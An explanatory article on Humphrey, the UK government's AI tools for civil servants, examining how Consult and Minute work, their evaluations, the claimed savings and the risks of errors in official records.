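# Humphrey: the UK government's AI tools for civil servants

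## What Humphrey is, who built it and what was promised

Humphrey is a package of five artificial intelligence (AI) tools for civil servants that the UK government announced on 21 January 2025. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team of engineers inside government, built all five. The name comes from Sir Humphrey Appleby, the senior official in the BBC comedy *Yes, Minister*, who spends much of the series talking his minister out of things. In the press release that launched the package, the UK government's *Shake up of tech and AI usage across NHS*, each tool had its own job:

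- Consult sorts the written answers that people and organisations send in when government asks for views on a proposal, and shows officials the main points on a dashboard.
- Minute transcribes meetings and writes summaries of them.
- Redbox is a chatbot for everyday work such as summarising policy and preparing briefings.
- Lex finds and summarises the laws that bear on a question.
- Parlex searches decades of debate in the Houses of Parliament.

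Other i.AI projects are often confused with these five. On the same day, ministers unveiled Connect, for the queue of energy projects waiting to join the electricity grid, and Scout, for spotting problems in the paperwork of large infrastructure projects. Dunton (2025) reported in *DSIT previews 'Humphrey' AI package for civil servants in £45bn productivity drive* that both were outside the package. Some later press reports count Caddy, which supports Citizens Advice services, and Medguard, which tests whether AI can improve prescribing, among the Humphrey tools. They are separate projects, and the Incubator for AI's home page, *Building a Better Britain with AI*, lists them that way. By September 2026 that page did not use the name Humphrey.

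### The promises of January 2025

The government wrote that all civil servants would have the package "soon", and some of the tools were ready that day. According to Global Government Forum's *Yes, civil servant* (2025), a report from the launch event, civil servants already had Redbox. Several central departments were using Minute in meetings with ministers, and some councils were trying it out. Consult, the tool ministers talked about most, was still processing data from past consultations.

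By June the government was describing Humphrey more modestly. Lord Vallance, a science minister, told the House of Lords that Humphrey "refers to a series of prototypes", and that Parlex was still in early user testing (Vallance (2025), in *Electronic Government*). That also seems a fairer description of what existed in January. A government digital service normally passes through an alpha phase (an early trial version) and a beta phase (a working version under test) before it goes live. In July 2026 the Incubator for AI's project page, *Building better government*, still listed Consult as in beta, Lex as live and Redbox as retired. Consult is due to reach all central departments only from 2027.

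The promise about money rested mainly on Consult. Departments were paying consultants and analysts around £100,000 each time to work through the responses to a consultation, the government wrote, and the job could take months. Consult would do it in hours. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, put it at "1,000 times faster and 400 times cheaper" than a human being. (His explanation of why consultations take so long, that officials must work through hundreds of years of legislation, fits Lex better than Consult.)

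The £100,000 saving may not be typical. A briefing at the launch event put the cost of public consultations at about £80 million a year, while i.AI later put the cost of analysing the responses by hand at around £20 million a year. The larger sum may cover more than analysis. The OECD counts around 500 consultations a year, so the average cost is £160,000 on the first figure and £40,000 on the second. If the second figure is right, £100,000 is the cost of analysing an expensive consultation, and most would save much less.

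The largest number in the press release, £45 billion of productivity savings a year, came from a government review of digital services published the same day. The figure covers better use of technology across the whole public sector and was not a forecast for Humphrey. Even if Consult saved the entire £80 million, that would be less than 0.2% of the target.

### The Incubator for AI

Oliver Dowden, deputy prime minister in the previous Conservative government, set up i.AI in November 2023. It began with 30 technical experts under Laura Gilbert, who ran data science at 10 Downing Street, and Dowden announced another 40 posts in February 2024, according to the team's first blog post, *Welcome to the i.AI* (Bew, 2024). Some of its ideas came from ministers and senior officials, and others from the team. Redbox started with a civil servant who came to a hackathon, an event where people build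 trial software in a day or two.

The team formally belonged to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government, but in practice it reported to Downing Street, as Gilbert later told a committee of the UK Parliament. After the July 2024 election, the new Labour government decided to move it to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In January 2025, the month Humphrey launched, i.AI merged into an enlarged Government Digital Service (GDS), which was then part of DSIT and is the central body that builds digital public services and sets standards for them. In a 2025 job advert, i.AI told recruits that the Cabinet Office would still employ them at first, with a transfer expected that June. By July 2026 the team had about 60 people, most from outside the civil service, according to its *About us* page.

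It is less clear where i.AI sits now. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, GDS moved to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), while responsibility for AI adoption across the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office. Both changes could apply to i.AI, which is part of GDS and works only on public sector AI, and the government's fact sheet on the changes doesn't list it. In September the government admitted to a parliamentary committee that it had still not settled where a few of DSIT's old functions would go, as MLex reported in *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026).

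i.AI is probably now part of DCMS. The best evidence is the UK government's online roadmap for digital government, which in December 2026 still listed i.AI under the Government Digital Service (GDS), and GDS describes itself as part of DCMS. The roadmap gives a Cabinet Office email address for the team, but this is weak evidence that i.AI is based there, because it used Cabinet Office addresses for Lex and Parlex while it was still in DSIT.

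### Government software, rented models

All five tools depend on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read and write language on request. Well-known examples are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. For Humphrey, i.AI built software around an existing LLM and did not train its own.

The tools generally work in the same way. An official supplies text, such as consultation responses or a question about the law. The i.AI program prepares the text, adds instructions and sends both to a company's model. The program then presents the text the model returns in a form the official can check and use, such as a dashboard for Consult or draft minutes for Minute.

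Some of the tools need another step before they use an LLM. Minute first converts speech into text with a transcription engine, then uses an LLM to summarise it. Lex and Parlex have to search a large collection of laws or debates for the relevant passages. i.AI has since partly redesigned Lex so that users can connect an LLM of their choice to the search.

The tools' skill with language therefore comes from suppliers' models, while i.AI provides the instructions, search, screens, security and testing. A tool can improve overnight when a supplier releases a better model. But each test result applies only to the combination of software and model that was tested, so old accuracy figures are no longer reliable once the model changes.

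The public learned which companies were involved through a freedom of information request by Ed Newton-Rex, chief executive of Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that license their training data. The Guardian published the answer in June 2025 in *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (2025). Consult, Lex and Parlex used OpenAI's GPT models, and Redbox used GPT, Claude and Gemini. The article named the model families but not the versions, and left out Minute.

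The government apparently had no overarching deal with any of the three companies. It paid for what it used through its existing cloud contracts (agreements to rent computing from large providers), so it could switch models as prices and quality changed. Whitehall sources told the newspaper that running Minute for a one-hour meeting cost less than 50p, and that the AI analysis of a big Scottish government consultation had cost less than £50. They expected total spending to grow as more officials used the tools, though the price of each use had been falling.

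### Publishing the code

i.AI publishes much of its software as open source, meaning under a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and reuse the code. Redbox came first. By November 2025 the Incubator for AI had 49 public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, the website where most open-source developers keep their work. They included Redbox, Consult, Minute and ThemeFinder, a package for finding the topics that recur in a set of answers. i.AI has also released Lex, and a component that lets an outside LLM search the parliamentary record.

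Many of the repositories carry the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. The code comes with no warranty. In February 2025, a few entries on the Incubator for AI's repository list showed no licence. Outsiders can read public code that has no licence, but they have no clear right to reuse it.

By November 2025, other GitHub users had made 51 copies of Redbox, 15 of Consult and 13 of Minute. This shows some interest, but making a copy takes one click, and the counts don't show how many of those users ran the software.

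A council that downloads Minute still has to turn it into a working service. It must open its own account with a model supplier, pay for each request, and find servers to host the program. Someone also has to satisfy the council's security and data protection staff. When the supplier withdraws a version of its model, someone has to choose a replacement and test it.

Staff are the main expense. Wani (2026), in *How to build an AI team in government*, estimated that an i.AI engineer on a salary of £105,000 to £115,000 costs the taxpayer £163,000 to £178,000 a year, including pension and overheads. Minute costs 50p an hour to run, so £163,000 would cover more than 320,000 hour-long meetings. Free code is a real help to organisations that already employ engineers, but the licence fee was probably never the obstacle for those that don't.

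### Buying from companies the government regulates

Newton-Rex, who campaigns against training AI on copyrighted work without payment, used the disclosure to argue that the government could not regulate AI companies effectively while "baking them into its inner workings as rapidly as possible". The government was deciding how copyright law should treat these companies. That same week, its data bill had passed its final stage despite opposition from musicians and writers who wanted stronger protection.

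DSIT replied that using the technology in no way limited its ability to regulate it. It compared itself to the NHS, which it said both buys and regulates medicines.

The comparison is poor because the NHS buys medicines but a separate body, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, decides which ones may be sold. The government is partly right, since the health secretary oversees both bodies, but in June 2025 DSIT itself housed i.AI and led policy on AI and, through the Intellectual Property Office, on copyright. The department has since been broken up, but buying and rule-making are still not fully separate, because AI strategy and public sector AI adoption both moved to the Cabinet Office.

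The government has a stronger case that it isn't locked in to its suppliers. It pays for the models as it uses them, it owns the software around them, and Redbox showed that one tool could run on three companies' models. The bills are also small enough, at £50 for a large consultation, that the government can afford to leave a supplier. Switching still takes work, because i.AI has to retest instructions tuned for one model on the next, and three of the four tools in the disclosure ran only on OpenAI's models.

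i.AI closed Redbox in 2025 because departments had by then bought Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini ready-made. Officials who had used a government-written chatbot with three interchangeable suppliers now use the suppliers' own software, which seems to make them more dependent on those suppliers than anything in Humphrey does.

Newton-Rex's objection is more convincing as a point about politics than about contracts. Ministers had told the public that £45 billion a year depended on getting technology adoption right, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, however small the government's cloud bill. But he did not identify any copyright decision that this had influenced. The reply did not address his complaint that the companies had built their models on creative work they had not paid for, which could be a reason not to buy from them even if the government can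 still regulate them.

He also wanted the government to keep a public record of Humphrey's mistakes. LLMs sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements that read like true ones. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and civil liberties campaigner, cited the precedent of Horizon, the faulty Post Office accounting system whose errors led to the wrongful conviction of branch operators.

Whitehall sources replied that the government regularly published accuracy evaluations from its trials and had guidance on keeping people in control of decisions. Those are useful, but he had asked for a running record of errors. An evaluation measures one version of a tool over a few weeks, usually with its builders watching. A running record would also include errors that appear later, in ordinary use, after somebody has changed the model.

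## Consult: sorting public consultation responses into themes

When the government consults the public on a proposal, it usually publishes a list of questions, many with a blank box for the answer. To find out which points keep coming up, officials traditionally read a sample of the answers and draw up a list of themes (short labels, such as "freedom of choice" in a consultation on junk food adverts). They then read every answer and tick the themes it mentions. Consult follows the same steps, but an LLM does most of the reading.

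### How Consult finds and assigns themes

The LLM part of Consult is the ThemeFinder package, written in the programming language Python. It sends the model a chain of instructions, and each step works on the results of the one before. The Incubator for AI's *Welcome to ThemeFinder* lists the stages, and DSIT described them more fully in Consult's transparency record, its entry in the government's public register of algorithmic tools. For each question, the process runs like this:

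1. The model adds background from the consultation to the question, so that it makes sense on its own.
2. It labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. The program puts answers with the same label into batches, and the model lists the themes in each batch.
4. The model merges overlapping themes, which turns the lists from all the batches into a much shorter one.
5. It rewords the themes neutrally, so that each names a subject without taking a side. An optional extra step cuts the list to a chosen number.
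6. Officials edit the list and sign it off.
7. The model goes through every answer again and assigns as many of the agreed themes as apply, or none, with a reason for its choice.
8. A dashboard shows officials how often each theme came up and lets them read the answers behind it.

Sign-off matters because the model can only assign themes that are on the list. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* explains that officials started from a long list of themes and could add, reword, split or combine them. They sometimes kept a less common theme because they thought it important. On the dashboard, they could filter answers by theme, type of respondent and the weight of evidence in the answer.

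Before settling on an LLM, i.AI tried BERTopic, an older tool that groups texts by similarity. Users often found its topics hard to understand, and they couldn't easily supply their own list of topics or assign an answer to more than one. According to the transparency record, Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the ThemeFinder package also works with Claude, Gemini and several open models. i.AI warns programmers on ThemeFinder's download page that "we don't recommend using this for critical use cases yet". The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has since used Consult for a consultation on disability benefits, which seems a fairly critical use, although it involved far more human checking than most users of the package would do.

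### Precision, recall and F1

To test step 7, i.AI compares the themes Consult gave an answer with the themes a human reviewer gave it. Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer assigns themes A, B and C to an answer, and Consult assigns A, B and D. Two of Consult's three themes match the reviewer's, so precision is 2/3. Consult also found two of the reviewer's three themes, so recall is 2/3, and so is F1. If Consult had assigned only A, precision would be 1 but recall would be 1/3, and F1 would drop to 1/2. A tool therefore can't get a high F1 score by assigning only the most obvious theme.

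i.AI works out F1 for each answer and takes the average. It leaves out answers to which neither side gave a theme, because F1 has no value there. The formula gives the same result whichever side counts as correct, so it can also measure how well two people agree.

### The four evaluations

The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, in early 2025, about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation drew more than 2,000 responses to six open questions. Six officials divided the answers among themselves and corrected the themes Consult had assigned where they disagreed with them. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the officials left the themes unchanged for 60% of answers. The average F1 score, which measures how closely Consult's themes matched the officials' corrected ones, was 0.76 out of 1. The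 officials took a median of 23 seconds to check an answer.

Themes moved only about one place in the ranking on average, though on each of four questions one theme moved four or five places. On the second question, Consult put theme A first with 318 answers and theme B second with 277. After the corrections, theme B led by 329 to 250. The government called the results "nearly identical", which is true of most of the list, but a minister is most likely to remember the top theme.

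Officials found sign-off harder. It took longer than they expected, each round was as difficult as the last, and they worried that the themes had to be perfect because nobody could change them afterwards. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations, although drawing up themes by hand is also hard work.

The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, gave Consult a much larger test. It received 50,114 responses, 96% of them through campaigns by groups such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. The commission merged campaign answers with answers to its own questions where the questions matched, and handled two of the campaigns separately. Its experts themselves read the long submissions from companies, regulators and charities. The "50,000 responses" in the government's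 publicity therefore probably include some that Consult never sorted.

Two groups of reviewers checked Consult's work on the water responses and left 64% to 69% of its answers unchanged, according to the Incubator for AI's *Insights* page. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. They can't have checked everything in that time, since even one answer from each respondent would have left about 1.6 seconds per answer.

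The most detailed evaluation is the Incubator for AI (i.AI)'s *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covers DWP's Pathways to Work consultation on reforming disability benefits. The consultation had 47,983 responses, according to FE News' *DWP Publishes Response to Pathways to Work Consultation*. The evaluation covered 87,738 answers to individual questions, so i.AI's figure of "over 85,000 responses" counts answers rather than people.

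The 125 reviewers worked in two phases. In the first, pairs of reviewers checked 1,000 answers to each of the 17 questions. Policy experts then revised the themes, and in the second phase single reviewers checked up to 5,000 more answers per question. They left 73% of answers unchanged, with a median time of 19 seconds. After the consultation closed, a further check of 3,400 answers gave an F1 of 0.849, so the themes still fitted the late responses.

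i.AI also looked for bias against disabled respondents and found none. F1 was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for people who did not. That is a useful result, but it covers disability only. It doesn't show how Consult handles weak written English, for example, and a bias that the reviewers shared would not show up at all.

DSIT's own call for evidence on digital inclusion had just 800 responses. ThemeFinder helped officials find the main themes sooner, and they trusted its sorting. They still had to read every response to write the report, so sorting may not be the slowest part of a small consultation.

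| Evaluation | F1, Consult and reviewer | Identical themes, Consult and reviewer | F1, two people | Identical themes, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government | 0.76 | 60% | one reviewer only | one reviewer only |
| Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 64–69% | 0.74 | 55% |
| DWP | 0.816 | 73% | 0.710 | 65% |

### Reviewers saw Consult's answers first

In all three evaluations in the table, reviewers started from the themes Consult had chosen. A reviewer who was tired or unsure could leave them unchanged, and that counted as agreement. So the scores probably overstate how often Consult picks the themes an official would have picked unaided.

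The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives the best clue to the size of this effect. It covers a similar tool that the department built with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for AI. The tool's F1 score was 0.75 when measured against labels from people who hadn't seen the AI's choices, and 0.93 when measured against labels that officials made by correcting the AI's choices. The two tests used different consultations, so seeing the AI's answer may explain only part of the gap.

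This also weakens i.AI's main claim, that people agree with Consult more than with each other. Suppose two reviewers each change 30% of Consult's answers, but never the same ones. Each matches Consult on 70% of answers, but they match each other on only 40%. Their agreement with Consult is higher because they both started from its answers. They would agree with each other more than with Consult only if they often made the same corrections.

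In the water figures, one group left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% of answers and the other for 69%, while 83% of answers were left unchanged by at least one group. If those figures describe the same answers, both groups left about 50% unchanged. They gave identical themes for 55%, so they made the same correction on only about 5%. This is some evidence that Consult made few plain mistakes, since two careful groups would have corrected those in the same way. But it also means that when the groups agreed, they had nearly always left Consult's choice alone.

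The UK government's press release on the water results, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, lists the 83% next to the 55%. That comparison is unfair because the 83% counts a match with either of two people. The fair comparison is between the 55% and Consult's 64% to 69% agreement with each person separately.

The DWP comparison has a different flaw. The score of 0.710 between two people comes from the first phase, while Consult's 0.816 comes from the second, after experts had improved the themes. For a separate set of campaign answers, i.AI published both comparisons from the first phase. Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42, compared with 0.48 between the reviewers. In the second phase, Consult's score on campaign answers rose to 0.86. i.AI doesn't explain the rise, but a score that can nearly double between phases must depend heavily on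 the themes and the reviewers as well as on Consult.

i.AI did run one small test, in 2024, in which people seem to have worked from scratch. Two policy advisers each labelled 600 answers from an old consultation, and a senior colleague decided what the right themes were. Consult matched the senior colleague 62% of the time and the advisers managed 70% to 73%. The advisers matched each other only 62% of the time.

 

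Consult is probably about as consistent as another official would be. When the Department for Transport tested its tool, the tool generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other. There is no good evidence yet that Consult does better than people. Outsiders can't easily check, because the tests for this step use sensitive data that i.AI keeps on its own systems, according to the Incubator for AI's *Internal i.AI contributors to ThemeFinder*.

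### Rare and unusual points

People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the share of responses that mention a theme doesn't show how common a view is among the public. One respondent may also spot a flaw that thousands of others missed. Consult is weakest at catching such points because it merges themes to shorten the list, and if a point is lost in merging, the model can't recover it when assigning themes to responses.

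In the Scottish evaluation, both Consult and the reviewers could choose "Other" for a point outside the list of themes. Consult used it 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. Some reviewers had overlooked an existing theme, or wanted to record that an answer was negative, which the neutral themes didn't let them do. But they later found that most of the points missing from the final list had been on Consult's original long list. Either the merging step or the officials' edits had removed them. Makinson and colleagues suggested keeping more of the long list in future.

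DWP's officials did start from the long list, and reviewers there marked only 4.5% of answers "None of the above". i.AI took this to mean that no common theme was missing, which seems right. But 4.5% is about 3,200 answers, any of which could contain something important. When i.AI checked the ranking of themes, it also left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers. In the water evaluation, reviewers added new themes to around 12% of responses, according to the Department for Transport.

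The transport department's own tool searches for rare themes as a separate task. Its officials also read a random sample of answers, large enough to make them about 95% confident that no main theme is missing. Consult relies more on officials noticing a rare point in the long list. The Water Commission's experts read long submissions individually, which protected organisations that could write them, but a member of the public who put an unusual idea in the web form had no guarantee that an expert would read it.

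### What members of the public thought

Nesta, a UK innovation charity, held 18 sessions on Consult with 144 people in May and June 2025. Each session lasted about three and a half hours and included short videos, group discussions and polls. In Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), 67% of participants agreed that Consult would benefit the consultation process and 10% disagreed. Fewer than half (45%) thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and 29% thought the opposite. i.AI described this as "strong overall support", which overstates the result. i.AI and an outside AI expert had reviewed the video scripts for accuracy and balance.

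Participants doubted that an LLM would understand sarcasm, regional slang or emotional language. Many disliked the use of an American company's model, and one said that OpenAI "should have nothing to do with providing services to the government". More than 75% still worried that someone might manipulate the model by deliberately feeding it misleading answers, even after hearing what i.AI planned to do about it.

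i.AI replied that it could switch models, and that its contract stopped OpenAI from storing the data or training on it. It was working with academics on the risk of manipulation and would try to attack the tool itself to find weaknesses. Some participants had asked whether the savings allowed for the cost of building and maintaining Consult. i.AI said it would aim to publish running costs for all its tools and hoped to add other costs later.

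Human oversight was the most popular safeguard, chosen by 85%. Participants accepted that officials might check only a sample, as long as the sample grew with the importance of the decision. In *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (May 2025), the UK government had already said departments would soon use Consult on major consultations "without officials manually reviewing every response individually". In the transparency record published the same day, DSIT acknowledged legal concerns about whether officials would still properly read and consider all responses, and said it was working through these concerns with lawyers.

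### How much time Consult could save

The Incubator for AI estimates that central government receives about 23 million answers to consultation questions a year, and that analysing them by hand takes 75,000 working days and costs £20 million. At that rate, an analyst gets through about 307 answers a day, spending about 88 seconds on each if the day is 7.5 hours long. Each answer costs about 87p to analyse.

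Ministers have talked about saving all 75,000 days, which would be possible only if nobody checked any answers. If officials checked every answer at the Scottish pace of 23 seconds each, they would need about 19,600 days, at a cost of roughly £5.2 million. That would still save about 55,000 days.

Even this estimate is probably too optimistic. The 23 seconds is a median, and almost a quarter of the Scottish checks took a minute or more. At an average of 40 seconds, checking would take 34,000 days. The estimate also leaves out theme sign-off, loading the data, writing the report and paying i.AI's engineers. Running the model on 23 million responses would cost only around £110,000, at the water consultation's rate of about half a penny per response.

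Checking a sample would save much more time, and the Water Commission's 22 hours suggest that this happens in practice. The Department for Transport, which treats checks on individual answers as optional, expects its own tool to save £1.5 million to £4 million a year across about 55 consultations, or £27,000 to £73,000 per consultation. Savings of the size i.AI describes are therefore plausible.

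The launch claim that Consult was 400 times cheaper than people comes from the small 2024 test. In that test, Consult took 3 minutes to do work that took people 6 hours, making it 120 times faster. DSIT published the times but not the costs behind the 400 figure, and the comparison covered only labelling.

### The rollout

By July 2026, i.AI had tested Consult on 26 live consultations and put the savings at over half a million pounds, or roughly £19,000 per consultation. The UK government's roadmap for digital government gives undated figures of 38 consultations across 10 departments and savings of "millions of pounds".

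These figures are hard to reconcile. "Millions" should mean at least £2 million. If i.AI's earlier total was close to £500,000, the 12 extra consultations would have had to save about £125,000 each, more than the £100,000 i.AI gives as the top price for having consultants do the analysis. Perhaps the extra consultations were unusually large, or i.AI changed its method, for example by counting avoided contracts instead of staff time. Neither page includes a calculation, so there is no way to tell.

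Consult survived the cuts that closed some other Humphrey tools, but its planned 2027 rollout to all central departments depends on further testing. In September 2026 the Incubator for AI could not take on new consultations and invited civil servants to join a waiting list, according to its page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The Department for Transport may not need to join, since its own tool had analysed 200,000 responses by the end of 2025.

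## Minute: transcribing and summarising meetings

Ministers' offices use Minute to write up meetings. Keir Starmer used it as prime minister for a meeting with the leaders of the devolved governments and regional mayors. i.AI then tried it in councils, where staff often have to write up conversations for people's care or housing records.

### From recording to minutes

i.AI outlines the process in the notes to its published code, *Minute*. NDX:Try's *Minute* page, on a government site where public bodies can try out cloud software, takes users through it:

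1. An official records the meeting in the app or uploads a recording, and picks a template for the minutes.
2. The program converts the file and sends it to a transcription engine, either Microsoft's or Amazon's, depending on the length and quality of the audio.
3. The engine turns the speech into text and separates the speakers. It can't tell who they are, so the official adds the names.
4. An LLM writes the minutes to the template, changing tenses and tidying grammar as it goes.
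5. The official checks the draft, which has citations to the transcript, and corrects it by hand or by asking the LLM for changes. The result downloads as a Word document.

A half-hour meeting takes about 5 to 10 minutes to transcribe. i.AI built Minute with Google's Gemini as the LLM, but the NDX:Try version uses Amazon's Nova Pro.

The code includes templates for Cabinet meetings, planning committees, care assessments and general meetings, and programmers can add their own. West Berkshire Council, which has tried the planning template, says the template predicts where each agenda item begins in the recording and then drafts the minutes item by item. The council uses Minute to help with drafting and does not treat its output as the final record.

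### The hour saved

In early tests in central government, i.AI found that Minute cut the time needed to write up a one-hour meeting by an hour. Vallance gave the House of Lords the same figure in June 2025. i.AI has not published how many people took part, whether it timed them or relied on their estimates, or whether the saving accounts for time spent checking the draft. In September 2026, i.AI was still promising a full analysis on its page *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*.

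Saving an hour is plausible for formal minutes. According to NDX:Try, these usually take two to four hours to write by hand, so Minute would save a quarter to a half of the work. NDX:Try also advertises finished minutes in under 15 minutes, but that seems to count only the software's time. An official who would only have jotted down three action points would not save an hour.

### The council pilot

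The fullest account of Minute in use is *Community led innovation in local government*, by the Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils. The LGA helped i.AI run a pilot in 2025. From 52 applicants, i.AI chose 25 councils, aiming for a spread of regions and uses. Each could nominate 25 staff for a six-week trial. Only 22 councils took part, with just over 400 users, or about 18 per council.

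Councils tried Minute in many kinds of meeting, including safeguarding reviews, contract negotiations and committee meetings. Many councils wanted their own templates, but i.AI couldn't write one for every team, so it focused on the most common needs. Some staff used the planning template for other long meetings.

i.AI also found more than 40 situations in which social workers had to complete long forms, reports or assessments. This is a count of places where Minute could help, and doesn't show that it worked well in all of them.

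At 50p per meeting, Minute cost less than £3 per user per month to run. About half the infrastructure cost was fixed, so the cost per user should fall as more people join. Adding one i.AI engineer, at £163,000 a year, would cost about £34 per user per month with 400 users but about £1 with 12,000, which is a strong argument for councils to share a service.

The time savings are users' own estimates. Some said Minute halved their note-taking time, and one council said it cut the time spent recapping meetings by up to 90%, depending on the type of meeting. The LGA did not publish a timed comparison or an error rate.

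The councils gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend Minute. The scores were fairly spread out, and about ten more councils gave a 9 or 10 than gave a 6 or lower. This is a good result for an early trial version, but the councils had volunteered, and the result excludes the three that dropped out.

### What slowed the councils down

Before starting the six-week trial, each council had to assess the risks to personal data and get approval from its own security and legal staff. This took more than a month in 41% of councils and less than two weeks in only 14%. i.AI dropped its plan to bring councils in by stages and instead let each one start when it was ready.

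The LGA called these checks a bottleneck, but the caution seems reasonable. Minute was still in alpha, there was no formal contract, and i.AI had not yet completed penetration testing (hiring experts to try to break in) or obtained security certificates. Some councils required people to agree explicitly to transcription, while others relied on a legal basis other than consent. Much of the delay came from councils duplicating each other's work, though, and Wokingham, which had tried Minute earlier, saved others some of it by sharing its paperwork.

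Users also had to connect through a virtual private network (VPN), a secure link to a private network, and couldn't sign in with their usual work account. Some needed more basic help, with one council reporting that some staff "didn't know what a 'browser' was". The LGA wrote that nearly two-thirds of councils found workforce skills at least a moderate barrier, but its description of the chart gives that share as "slightly or moderate", which is milder.

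The three councils that dropped out did so mainly because they lacked the staff to set up Minute, train people and test it. Their employees were also already trying several other AI tools. The VPN conflicted with some councils' technology policies, live transcription did not work, and recording failed on some devices. The councils also didn't know what Minute would cost later or whether it could handle many users at once. None of them cited poor minutes as a reason, but they left after initial discussions and had little chance to judge the quality.

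### False statements in official records

The transcription engine can transcribe a word incorrectly or attribute a sentence to the wrong speaker. The LLM can then leave out something important or add something nobody said.

If a tenant tells a housing officer "I haven't missed a payment" and the engine transcribes it as "I have missed a payment", the summary will repeat the error and its citation will lead to a transcript containing the same error. Only the recording or the officer's memory can reveal the mistake.

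Citations help the officer catch statements the LLM has invented, because the officer can see that the transcript doesn't support them. They don't help with omissions, which the officer can find only by remembering what was said or by reading the whole transcript, which uses up some of the time Minute was supposed to save.

Someone who attended the meeting is best placed to check a draft, ideally on the same day. A manager who reads it a month later can judge only whether it sounds plausible. Organisations can choose how long Minute keeps their data, but once a council deletes a recording, it may be unable to settle a dispute about what someone said.

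Notes that officers write themselves also contain mistakes, especially when written from memory days later. Minute produces drafts sooner, so it could make some records more accurate. A useful test would compare the errors left in officers' own notes and in Minute's drafts after an ordinary, hurried check, but i.AI has not published one.

The best independent research comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society. The institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* reports that the interviewees described benefits including less paperwork and better relationships with the people they support.

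The institute also warned that harmful inaccuracies could enter official documents. CARE (2026), a Christian policy charity, mentions reports that people's records contained false warnings about suicidal thoughts. A false warning could affect how other professionals treat someone long after the meeting.

Social workers took full responsibility for what the tools wrote, but they differed widely on how accurate the tools were and what human oversight involved. Eichler (2026) reported in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that councils prioritised efficiency over the effects on people receiving care in their own evaluations.

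The study covered AI transcription in social work generally and did not test Minute. Some interviewees may have used Minute, since the council pilot took place in the same year. But according to CARE, 85 councils were using such tools in social care, and most of them must have had a different one. Interviews can show that a type of error happens, but not how often it happens with Minute.

People receiving care also seem to want a human check. In an experiment presented on slides published by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, researchers randomly gave 1,127 carers one of three scenarios, in which a social worker took notes by hand, used a commercial tool called Magic Notes and checked the summary, or used the tool without checking. The carers were fairly happy with the checked summary and strongly disliked the unchecked one. However, they were judging a description, and a promise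 that a human checks everything would sound just as reassuring if the human only skimmed the summary.

### Justice Transcribe

i.AI released Minute's code to the public on 1 October 2025, but its most widely used descendant is older than that. The Ministry of Justice had already made a fork, meaning a separate version developed from a copy of the code, for probation officers, who supervise offenders in the community. By October it had finished a pilot of this tool, Justice Transcribe, in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales and was extending it to 1,000 officers, according to i.AI's page *Building better frontline services*. The ministry must therefore have had the code before its public release.

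More than 12,000 probation officers now have Justice Transcribe. It had summarised over 150,000 meetings by 12 February 2026 and over 1.5 million by 14 September, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. In late summer that worked out at about four meetings per officer per week, so the tool is in regular use.

The ministry counted those meetings from usage records but has not measured the time saved in the same way. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) assumes a saving of 10 minutes per meeting and calls the result illustrative. On that assumption, the total saving over 1.5 million meetings would be 250,000 hours. i.AI claimed that Minute saved an hour per meeting, which would make the total six times as high. Probation notes are probably much shorter than formal minutes, so i.AI's figure is a poor guide to frontline work.

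The percentage savings claimed also vary. i.AI reports a 50% cut in note-taking time, the Ministry of Justice reported 75% from its pilot, and a minister cited more than 70% in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Probation*. Saving 10 minutes would cut a 20-minute job by 50% or a 13-minute job by about 75%, so all three figures could be roughly right for different officers.

The ministry's forecast of 450,000 hours saved a year is also a modelled estimate. At 10 minutes saved per meeting, it would require 2.7 million meetings a year, compared with about 2.3 million at the late-summer rate. The forecast is achievable if the 10-minute figure is right. i.AI's page gives a much larger potential saving of up to 240,000 days a year, or about 1.8 million hours.

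The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, published a case study of Justice Transcribe in October 2026. The Scottish Legal News article on it, *England*, gives the saving as 450,000 hours. This matches the ministry's forecast, so it is probably not a separate measurement.

Officers seem to like the tool. By June 2026 they had left over 63,000 reviews in the app, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5. That is about one review for every 13 meetings, and the ministry warns that voluntary ratings may not represent all users. An officer can also give a summary five stars without noticing a mistake in it.

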